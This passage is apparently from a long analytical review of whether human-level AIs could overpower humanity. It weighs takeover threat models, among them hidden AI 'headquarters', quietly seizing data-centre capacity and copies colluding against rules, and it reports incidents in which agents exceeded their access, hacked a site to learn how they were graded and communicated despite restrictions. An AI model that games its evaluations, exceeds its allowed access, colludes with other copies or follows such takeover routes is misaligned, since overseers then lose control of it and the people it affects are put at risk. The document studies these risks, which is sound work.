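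An acceleration could also be uneven. By Amdahl's law, if AI can't reduce half the cost of training, eliminating the other half only doubles overall efficiency, and the acceleration then ends. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but not at broader work. A system could then become superhuman at AI benchmarks while barely improving at handling unfamiliar situations.

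### How much does AI already speed up research?

At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Engineers there merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. But eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering from research, which includes deciding what to try. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase in code would still mean each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

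In tests of research judgement at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers in 64 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

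Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. It also noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

Even a true fourfold gain in labour would not make AI progress four times faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. In the production function with a = 0.5, fivefold labour roughly doubles the pace if r is between −0.4 and 0. For doubling to require 40-fold labour, r would have to be nearly −1, or experiments would need a much greater weight.

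The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

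METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

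Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. AI was doing very little research then. A single doubling of the pace therefore doesn't prove there is a feedback loop, which would have to keep raising the pace.

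METR's result doesn't settle the value of r either. With a = 0.5 and experiment compute held at 1, raising the pace to 1.8 takes about 3.5 times the labour if r = −0.2, and 9 times if r = −1. Research labour is so hard to measure that either increase is conceivable. The two values differ far more in how much further the pace could rise. At r = −1, it could hardly rise further without more chips for experiments. If AI raised the pace to four or five times its earlier level without a matching increase in those chips, that would rule out the most pessimistic values of r.

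### If the loop is weak

If the loop is strong, AI would stay at human level only briefly, and the question would soon be whether people could resist something much cleverer than themselves. If it is weak, AI might stay near human level for years, and the argument that general AI with large amounts of computing power is dangerous would then depend only on how many AIs could run and how fast.

Even a weak feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research modestly, would increase the number of AI workers. If they only doubled the pace of progress, training efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If the computing needed to run models fell by a similar factor, the same chips could run many more workers, even if none of them was more capable.

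## Could a large population of human-level AIs overpower humanity?

Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which is also the best-known argument that human-level AIs could overpower humanity. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is a much stronger claim than saying they could do great damage. He leaves aside why they would try.

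### The argument in five steps

Older accounts of an AI takeover usually gave the machine what Bostrom called cognitive superpowers, such as the ability to manipulate people at will or to out-plan every human institution. Karnofsky does without them:

1. Each copy can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.
2. The developer runs several hundred million copies on the chips that trained the first one. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.
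3. The copies earn money, which pays for more chips, and do research that lets each chip run more copies. Their numbers may reach billions, and their economy may come to match the human one.
4. The copies gain property and human allies, so that people can no longer easily switch them all off.
5. They build up more money, machines and weapons than the people opposing them, and win.

Karnofsky also explicitly assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". The last two steps depend on this premise.

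He illustrates the conclusion by asking the reader to imagine highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and multiplying fast, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would find that alarming, but the comparison leaves out the AIs' greatest weakness. Unlike the people on the other planet, the AIs depend on electricity that people on Earth could cut off.

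### Who gets the money?

If the numbers in the second step hold, much of the third step would follow from ordinary business decisions. Companies would buy chips to run more copies of an AI worker that brought in more money than it cost to run, without any prompting from the AIs. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves during this growth because good behaviour makes their numbers grow. A reader of the essay's forum version asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that at least as much money again would probably become available once the system had proved itself, which seems likely.

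The copies' earnings would belong to their owners, though. Copies that work for a company can't openly spend its revenue on a rebellion, so after the third step they would have a large population housed in other people's buildings, with few resources of their own. Each copy would also earn less as their numbers rose, because a hundred million extra programmers would compete with one another for customers, and in trading, one copy's profit is often another's loss. These numbers make an AI economy as large as the human one possible, but the AIs would not automatically control it.

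### Bodies and off switches

Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need bodies to fight, because they could recruit people, operate robots and other equipment remotely, and earn money. This is a serious argument because these methods already work. Managers direct staff they have never met, and contractors do physical jobs for clients they know only by email. The argument shows that AIs could act in the physical world, but not that they could hold their own in a war.

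In *Set Sail For Fail?* (Nintil, 2022), José Luis Ricón points out a limit on recruiting allies. Hitler's oratory succeeded partly because many Germans already felt humiliated after the First World War. Ricón argues that no speaker could have persuaded the country that paperclips were the only thing worth making. An AI with strange aims would thus have trouble starting a mass movement. It could still pay people who didn't know whom they were working for, and the fourth step needs only a modest number of them.

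The second objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky concedes that this would make a takeover harder, and that the AIs would need a headquarters, his term for property where they could run servers without interference. Human allies might own the property in their own names. Or the AIs might keep working on a company's machines while hiding what they were doing. A headquarters could grow, split up, or acquire enough weapons and allies that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

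One part of this reply is an argument that switching off AIs does more damage as people come to depend on them. A country that shut down every suspect system might lose the use of its own servers and machines while the AIs' headquarters kept running. The other part is a guess that the AIs would find a safe place before anyone stopped them. Karnofsky thinks they "would likely be able to find some way" and offers his scenarios as speculative examples. Whether such a plan stayed hidden would depend on how good the monitoring was, as well as on how many AIs there were.

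Many people expect warning signs before an AI takeover. Karnofsky guesses that there would be some, but notes that in revolutions people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them. A reader of the forum version replied that civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have a reason to unite against it, though the reader admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is imperfect. The comparison with revolutions does show that a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety, but both sides are guessing how quickly people would react.

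### Few AIs and plenty of hardware

Karnofsky credits Carl Shulman with the idea that the danger might grow if people built human-level AI but ran very little of it. Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone able to buy or rent a lot of computing power could turn it into a lot of AI workers. A single AI that got loose could use a few human allies to rent servers, run copies of itself, earn money and rent more. Outsiders might think it was a trading firm that spent a lot on computing. In a world already full of AIs, it would have to compete with them for hardware.

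The AI could expand even if few chips were idle, as was the case in 2026. A human-level AI would probably earn more per chip than most of the software it displaced, so it could outbid the existing users. How fast its population grew would depend on the profit. Suppose each copy earns 20 percent more than its rent every month, and the AI spends everything it earns on running copies. The population then grows a hundredfold in about 25 months. If each copy earns twice its rent, the same growth takes less than seven months.

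Karnofsky thinks a world with few human-level AIs would be in many ways even more dangerous than one with huge numbers of them. The tinder argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because such a world would also have few possible sparks, and the AIs' owners could watch each one more closely. Shulman's point does show that the number of copies running today is a poor measure of the danger, because that number could change within months.

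### Ricón's objection to the numbers

Ricón thinks the essence of Karnofsky's essay is correct, although he considers the scenario less likely and rejects the enormous population. Ricón objects that Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies counts only arithmetic and ignores memory, and takes OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. By arithmetic alone, the 1,024 chips that supposedly trained it could have run something like 100,000 copies, each producing one token a second. But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and each chip held at most 32, so the chips had room for only about

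1,024 × 32 ÷ 350 ≈ 94 copies.

Ricón was willing to multiply this by 100 to allow for later gains in efficiency, which gives about 9,000.

Ricón is right that memory matters, but his calculation counts copies of a model's weights, and many sessions can share one copy. Estimates based on the supply of memory chips still put the number of agents that existing hardware could run on the best models at 30 to 170 million. Ricón's objection therefore rules out Karnofsky's shortcut, but the population could still be large.

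Ricón bases his argument on speed, memory and good planning, and doesn't think the danger depends on a large population of AIs. He imagines a version of Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster. The company would lose no time to meetings, staff turnover or office politics. Ricón believes it could threaten humanity's existence given enough time, even without new physics, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. He leaves those three out of his argument because he thinks they put sensible people off the subject.

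This imaginary company is well above human level in speed, and Ricón's AGI also plans better than people do. The real Google has more than 100,000 employees and a vast number of chips, yet it could not conquer a small country. The two companies differ mostly in speed and unity of purpose. Ricón's example therefore supports the view that many human-level minds could be dangerous if they acted as one, but it leaves open whether they would act that way.

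Ricón also doubts that an AGI could spread itself across the internet. Home computers have too little memory for a large model, and a model split among many of them would run slowly because its parts would have to wait for data from one another. He concludes that an AGI would have to run in a few large data centres, where defenders could find it. Shulman, who reviewed the essay, answered that distributed computing is more workable than Ricón claims, and that an AI could seize much of a data centre's capacity without its owners noticing. Ricón accepted the second point and took it as a reason to secure the large data centres. He thinks the odds of an AI victory can be changed, and that making the world harder to take over might be easier than making AI share human aims.

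### Energy, economics and physics

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects this whole line of thought. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion, Mueller argues that energy, economics and physics limit what intelligence can do, so greater intelligence should not be equated with greater power over the world.

Energy limits Karnofsky's population less than one might think. At the best rate a 2026 benchmark found for a cheaper model, the chips for 300 million sessions would need about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. A top model would need many times more. The demand for electricity matters more as a weakness for the AIs, because anything that draws so much power is easy to find and can be cut off. The third step faces economic limits, since owners keep the earnings and competition drives them down. Physical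 constraints slow the fifth step, because factories take years to build and weapons need testing.

These limits are a strong objection to scenarios in which a single brilliant machine wins within a week by inventing new technology. They are a weaker objection to the argument from quantity, which assumes only that the AIs could do what large organisations of people can already do. Armies and weapons laboratories have always been subject to the same physical limits, and some have destroyed whole societies. Mueller's case gives good reason to expect a slow and visible contest, but is less useful for predicting who would win.

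### Would human level be enough?

The forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* explains why the question matters to safety researchers. They can run human-level AI and learn from it how to align its successors if it is fairly safe, but may never get the chance if it is deadly. The post considers a colony of "ems" (software emulations of a human mind) with identical values, which might make them extraordinarily good at coordinating. They could also run fast and try out improvements on copies of themselves.

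According to the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, believes that ems of a human genius could "very likely" improve themselves enough in this way to set off an intelligence explosion. The post also guesses that even without an intelligence explosion, many fast copies researching new weapons would probably be enough to overpower humanity. The copies would first have to take over the servers they run on, but running the copies might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor.

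In Yudkowsky's view, human-level AIs would be dangerous mainly because they would not stay at human level, so this gives little direct support to the argument from quantity. In an exchange with Tallinn, he puts the level from which an AI would boost itself to strong superintelligence "not ... very far above the human level". His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is unusually favourable to this kind of learning, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games.

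Some commenters on the post thought it had assumed the answer. One said that huge numbers of perfectly coordinated minds, running many times faster than people, amount to a superintelligence. The same commenter added that, for decades, computers might run human-level intelligence at only a fiftieth of human speed. Language models already write much faster than people speak, so systems like them seem unlikely to be that slow, although the first AGI might be too expensive to run at scale. Another commenter suggested that early AGIs might have less drive to make long-term plans for gaining power, because evolution rewarded such plans in humans and training may not.

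The commenters also disagreed about what history shows. Hardly anyone has patiently tried to kill all of humanity, so there is little evidence of how such attempts go. People have tried to wipe out particular groups, and one commenter was reassured that few succeeded. Another replied that the successes are a stronger reason for pessimism than the failures are for optimism. Both kinds of attempt are weak evidence about AIs, because the people involved needed other humans to carry out their plans.

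The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI might not need a civilisation, for two reasons. The first is that humans need large numbers because each person is limited, whereas an AI can be far more capable than any person. This reason applies only to superhuman AI, so it doesn't support the claim that human-level AIs could overpower humanity.

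It is well established that once computers can do something at all, they can usually do it on an enormous scale soon afterwards. So if a million copies of a human-level AI could take over, a million copies would be running soon after the first was built, though the interval could stretch to years if the first AGI were very expensive. By the site's estimate, about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were already running at any given time in August 2025. The AIs also wouldn't need to build an industrial base from nothing, because they could use existing factories, laboratories and computers until they had something better. But today's fleets of AIs "aren't all working in harmony", according to the site.

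### Would the copies want the same thing?

The last common objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, and these would hold one another in check. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because what matters then is the total strength of the AIs against that of the people. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would all be on one side, which is the point in dispute.

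A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let N be the number of AIs and s the share that joins the attack, and suppose that the rest help the defenders. The attackers then outnumber the defending AIs by

s·N − (1 − s)·N = (2s − 1)·N.

If 300 million AIs all joined an attack on humanity, people would face 300 million opponents. If 60 percent joined and the rest defended humanity, the attackers would outnumber the defending AIs by 60 million. If fewer than half joined, the defenders would have more AIs than the attackers, as well as the human population and its armies. This compares only numbers, and attacking may be easier than defending, so a minority could still do terrible harm. But a shortage of money or property would only weaken the attack, while a lack of common purpose would also turn AIs into defenders.

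Readers of the forum version asked Karnofsky whether the AIs would share an aim. One suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up cooperation among powerful AIs that optimise hard. Another asked why AIs that emerge in different settings for different purposes wouldn't be as varied as people. Karnofsky replied that there is no clear answer, but he thought AIs made by very similar processes were reasonably likely to have many goals in common or to find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans.

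Copies of a single model seem more likely to work together, since they have the same weights. But they would do so naturally only if they aim for the same state of the world, rather than each pursuing its own task, client's interests or survival. Having the same values doesn't guarantee this. For example, two copies of a trading program that each try to make as much money as possible for their own client are competitors, even though their goals are worded identically. Copies also receive different instructions and build up different notes, so they can come to view the situation differently.

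Even AIs with a common aim would need a plan. The forum post *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* notes that much of Karnofsky's scenario seems to require a central strategist to maintain an accurate picture of the world and direct the others. It also raises the questions of what abilities AIs would need to match the US military's picture of the world, and which alarms they would set off while acquiring those abilities. Human-level AIs could probably fill the strategist's role, as people do, but they would have to do so without their owners noticing.

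A plot becomes harder to keep secret as more AIs know about it. If each has an independent chance r of revealing it, the chance that all N keep quiet is (1 − r)^N. With r at one in a million, that chance is 99.9 percent for a thousand conspirators, 37 percent for a million, and practically zero for 300 million. But copies of one model are far from independent, so either nearly all of them or none of them might report the plot. The plotters might also give most of the workers useful tasks without telling them about the plot.

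The best experimental evidence comes from *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether copies of a model would break a rule together without any means of agreeing to do so. In each game, between 2 and 128 copies took the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, and each copy's private notes contained only two of them. The instructions forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and did not mention that other copies were playing. All the copies could edit a public wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by typing the exact title of the page.

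Success therefore required a Schelling point, the same choice made by several parties without communicating, as when two strangers who want to meet both go to the main railway station. Averaged over five models, copies without an answer found and used a forbidden one 17 percent of the time in pairs, 39 percent in groups of 16 and 56 percent in groups of 128. Much of the increase comes from chance, because larger groups have more copies that might post an answer where another copy looks. If each copy with an answer has an independent 10 percent chance of posting it under the title that another copy looks up, the chance of finding an answer is 10 percent with one such copy and 57 percent with eight. In the largest groups, some copies also followed the example of others. With 64 copies, Google's Gemma 3 27B posted an answer 38 percent of the time after seeing a page with 16 to 31 notes, and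 68 percent after seeing one with 32 to 63.

Mixing models made the forbidden sharing harder. Two copies of Gemma chose the same title 64 percent of the time, and two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so 30 percent of the time, but a Gemma and a Qwen matched only 5 percent of the time. In a half-and-half group, two randomly chosen copies would match 26 percent of the time, versus an average of 47 percent in the two unmixed groups. This supports the hope that rival AIs would work together less easily than copies of one model. However, the benefit of mixing shrank in bigger groups, and AIs that could message each other wouldn't have to guess which title the others would choose.

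A model's behavior mattered more than its capability. Among groups of 128, the rate ranged from 13 percent for one model to 93 percent for another. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers while the rule was in force, but did so in 55 percent of cases without it. Two newer Claude models almost never shared answers, with or without the rule. Tan and colleagues designed the game to imitate incidents in 2026 in which real agents used shared sites as message boards. The game shows that copies can find one another and break a rule without a leader or a plan. But passing on a quiz answer helps with the task each copy already has, so the experiment is only weak evidence that copies would adopt a common aim against people.

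### Without a common government

AIs might not need perfect unity. Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes how AIs of roughly human-level power could organize collective action in stages. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money and vote online, and eventually pay for their own protection through taxes. Much of this would happen in public, which would give people time to respond. Goldstein adds that poorly coordinated AIs could still fight a guerrilla war, particularly in a state with weak institutions. That might be a catastrophe for the country, but it would fall well short of the total defeat that Karnofsky has in mind.

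Conflicting aims also don't have to lead to war, because both sides lose something by fighting. Goldstein uses a standard bargaining model. Let p be the AIs' chance of winning everything, and let a and h be the losses the AIs and the people would suffer from the war, as fractions of what they are fighting over. The AIs can expect p − a from fighting, and the people 1 − p − h. Both sides do better with any peace that gives the AIs a share between p − a and p + h. If p is 0.3 and each side's loss is 0.1, that means any share between 0.2 and 0.4.

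Such a bargain may fail if the sides disagree about p, which is likely when AI abilities are hard to measure. It may also fail if p is changing, as it would be with an AI population that multiplies every year. Suppose both sides expect p to reach 0.8 next year. The AIs will accept no less than 0.7 then, leaving the people at most 0.3, whereas fighting now gives the people an expected 0.6. The AIs could promise not to use their future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise. People therefore have a reason to act early, and hostile AIs have a reason to hide until they are strong.

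If these estimates are right, a large and productive AI population is quite plausible, because companies would have ordinary commercial reasons to build it. It is much less certain that the AIs could acquire their own property or win a war, though a united population of that size would have a real chance. The weakest assumption is that the AIs would share a hostile aim. Companies have no commercial reason to give them one, developers are trying to prevent it, and the attack could collapse without it. A shared aim would be much easier to achieve if a human owner wanted the attack, because the owner could give every copy the same orders.

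## Does the danger come from intelligence, or from power, access and motive?

Some writers think AGI is the wrong concept for judging danger, because a crude system that controls missiles can do far more harm than a brilliant one with no connection to the outside world. They would ask what a system can affect, how it got that influence, and whether it or its owner has anything to gain from harm. The usual reply is that an adaptable system can gain access that nobody gave it.

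### Simple systems in dangerous places

A system far below human level is dangerous if it controls something dangerous. An early-warning system with authority to launch missiles could kill millions of people if it mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack, even if it were less adaptable than a mouse. A more intelligent system in the same role might be safer, because it might notice the mistake.

Simple decision rules can also do damage slowly. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, points out that every decision-maker, human or artificial, has to work with a simplified model of the world. If the model counts only the decision-maker's own gains and leaves out trust, exploiting cooperative partners may appear to be the best choice. Widespread use of such models would make people less willing to cooperate, and so less able to respond to threats such as climate change. More computing power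 wouldn't help, because it would make a system that pursued the wrong quantity better at exploiting people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that test scores are evidence about a system's capabilities but not a direct measure of existential risk. Assessing that risk also requires specifying where people use the system, how it might fail or be misused, and what would happen next. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, though losing control at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at more crucial ones. A shop that no longer understands its pricing software has lost some control over its prices, but it can still switch the software off.

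All this shows that harm doesn't require much intelligence, but intelligence may still add to the danger. The faulty warning system would make the same mistake every time, and engineers who found the cause could fix it, whereas an adaptable opponent would respond to the fix.

### Power-intelligence

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of AGI with "power-intelligence" in assessments of existential risk. It argues that the usual concept of AGI leaves out how an AI's abilities and strategies depend on the other agents around it. Power-intelligence is an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain several agents. The paper counts an AI as dangerous if it combines high power-intelligence with relations that might reward it for harming others. The relations it examines include competition, dependence and complementarity.

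Like Legg and Hutter's measure, power-intelligence covers many environments, but it measures influence instead of reward. The following example illustrates the idea but does not use the paper's formula.

A town's power station produces 100 units of electricity. An AI that runs a data centre gets 30 units, and the residents get 70. By outbidding them, or by breaking into the grid's controls, the AI could take 60 and leave them 40. Let its influence be the largest loss it can impose by such a seizure, which is 30 units. If it could do the same in three similar towns, its power-intelligence would be

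(30 + 30 + 30) ÷ 3 = 30.

A system that could do it in only one of the towns, because someone there had left it a password, would score (30 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 10.

Now suppose the AI's goal is to get as much electricity as possible. Under pure competition, the seizure doubles its supply at the residents' expense, so the AI is dangerous in the paper's sense.

The result changes if the AI depends on the residents. Suppose they maintain the power station and need at least 50 units to do so. If the AI takes 60 percent of the output, maintenance stops and output falls to 40 units. The AI then gets 24, fewer than the 30 it started with. The residents would be left with 16, so the AI could hurt them even more than before, but it would lose by doing so.

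The residents are worse off if they depend on the AI. If only the AI knows how to run the station, it can threaten to stop, and the residents would be better off giving up 30 units than losing all 70. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns similarly of a society that comes to depend on a system of AI agents whose goals then change. Bengio and colleagues call it a passive loss of control when people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they no longer govern the outcome. If the AI and the residents do complementary work, each side produces more with the other's help, so both lose if they stop working together.

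The example also shows that an AI can become dangerous without changing. If the town bought robots that could maintain the station, the AI would no longer need the residents, and the seizure would bring it 60 units instead of 24. The residents' safety would have depended on their usefulness to the AI, and human-level AI would make people less necessary.

Power-intelligence only partly succeeds as a replacement for AGI, though. The system with one password gets a low score, yet it is as dangerous to that one town as the other system is. And an agent that keeps its influence across many environments while other agents try to stop it has to cope with situations nobody prepared it for, which is very close to adaptability. The concept is therefore useful mainly because the second half of its definition makes danger depend on relations as well as abilities.

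Agents can cause harm even when their interests aren't opposed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims fail to act together, and from collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do when tested, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They think power is what matters for AI's effects on the world. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies slowly and under human control.

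Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that more capability need not bring more power. Benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, so institutions can intervene at many points between a success in the laboratory and its effects on the world. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Becoming more intelligent doesn't give an AI a bank account or a licence to practise medicine, for example. The essay adds that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

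Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their expectation that a growing share of people's work will be controlling AI. Supervising so many agents would be demanding but not absurd. If 100 million agents each needed one minute of human attention an hour, about 1.7 million people would have to be on duty at all times, which means about 7 million full-time jobs. But one minute an hour is very little time to understand what a fast agent has been doing.

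The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks the main disagreement is over whether more capable models inevitably become more powerful. dkalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to push AI past many of the obstacles. This is a good objection to relying on slow adoption. It is a weaker objection to deliberate limits, such as requiring a person to approve every large payment, although competition would put pressure on those too.

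Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the best bots matched a team of professionals in the summer of 2026. The prediction could still hold, because the bots did not outperform the professionals, but the argument from quantity only requires AI to match people.

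The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against equating intelligence with power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he argues, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world. Political leaders are powerful because huge numbers of people accept their authority and work with them.

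The example is a good objection to a definition of intelligence based on what someone actually achieved. It is a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, which averages performance over many environments, including ones where the agent starts with no followers. Still, Patel is right that skill at reasoning brings an individual only modest power. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

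Patel says groups are different from individuals. Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. This is close to the argument from quantity, with firms in place of a hostile population. A reader of the essay went further, arguing that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue shared goals without the politics that decides which humans lead. The weak point, as in Karnofsky's scenario, is the assumption that the copies would share goals.

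### Can an adaptable system find its own access?

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that an AI's missing abilities may not protect people, because an AI that is bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand can pay or persuade a person to solve it. The same applies to missing permissions, because an employee with the right pass can open a door for someone without one. The essay concludes that existential risk does not require full AGI, and that what matters is the strategic power a system has in its actual situation. This power depends on both the system's abilities and the controls that limit what it can do.

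Adaptability makes controls harder to design because people have to anticipate how a system might get round them. Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 safeguards, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of containing a gap that nobody noticed. The chance of at least one gap is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

An adaptable program could look for security gaps of any kind, whereas a narrow one could exploit only those its designer had foreseen. Many copies of the adaptable program could also search at once. Defenders can run the same search first, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems.

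Events in 2026 provided evidence of this. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis.

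80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats the incidents as confirmation of arguments that used to be theoretical, and argues that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, replies that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. These accounts are largely compatible, since poor restrictions left a gap and the agents were adaptable enough to find and use it. If such gaps are common, tracing the incidents to poor restrictions is not very reassuring.

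The agents gained technical access to computers, which is only one kind of power. A stolen password doesn't confer authority over people, such as command of an army. An AI would find it much harder to take that sort of authority than to receive it from people who had come to trust its work. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building AGI, thinks either is possible. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it".

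Capability and power are distinct, but an adaptable system can use its capability to gain power. A chess program can affect only what its owner allows, while an adaptable agent with tools may find ways to affect more than its owner first allowed.

### Autonomy, planning and awareness

Aguirre defines an AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels that match or exceed top human ability. Autonomy means acting independently, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at mental tasks, so adaptability alone is not enough. A chatbot that needs constant supervision may be general without being autonomous, while a self-driving car is autonomous only within a narrow job. Aguirre proposes hard caps on computing power and wants developers to build "Tool AI" that doesn't combine all three properties at that level.

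The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids the term AGI altogether. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
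- Strategic awareness means that this model shows with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Carlsmith's first condition is stricter than the argument from quantity, which doesn't require any copy to outperform the best humans at anything. A large group of copies might meet the condition together, as a research institute can outperform any single scientist. A capable office worker who can plan a project and knows that a bigger budget would help has modest forms of the abilities that the second and third conditions require. A system that adapts as well as a person would probably have them too, unless its developers managed to prevent it.

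An AI may also be dangerous if a person supplies what it lacks. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no strategic awareness and didn't need any, because the people who directed it had it. An AI without aims of its own could carry out much broader plans than Stuxnet's for a user. Tool AI therefore reduces the danger from the system's own aims more than the danger from its user's aims.

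Carlsmith also doesn't assume that one AI would take over, or that all AIs would be on the same side. Many systems might compete with one another and still leave people permanently without power. This partly answers the objection that rival AIs would hold each other in check, since they may do so without protecting people. But for people to lose power this way, most of the AIs would have to be indifferent to human interests. Carlsmith also notes that a world with many such systems would probably have much better ways to detect and resist bad behavior, some of them using AI.

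### Why would it seek power?

*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, states that loss of control requires propensities as well as capabilities. Propensities are a system's tendencies, such as seeking power or breaking rules.

The main reason to expect harmful propensities is instrumental convergence. This is the idea, which Bostrom made well known, that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as money, computing power and continued operation, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the resulting argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems would probably seek power in dangerous ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* stresses that even an agent with no lust for power has good reason to become stronger if it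 wants to survive among potential attackers and has nobody to protect it.

Some versions of the argument also include the claim that most possible goals leave no place for humans. In Koçak and colleagues' podcast interviews, this claim was part of the most common pessimistic line of reasoning, which 12 speakers used. Taken alone, it is a poor guide to the goals an AI will have, because developers don't pick goals at random from all possible ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a better argument, that competition may gradually favour agents whose goals help them spread, whatever goals their developers started with.

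In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the mathematical results that are supposed to show that AI would seek power. More generally, an agent may not pursue something just because it is useful. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people don't rob banks, because robbery has drawbacks and they care about things other than their main goal.

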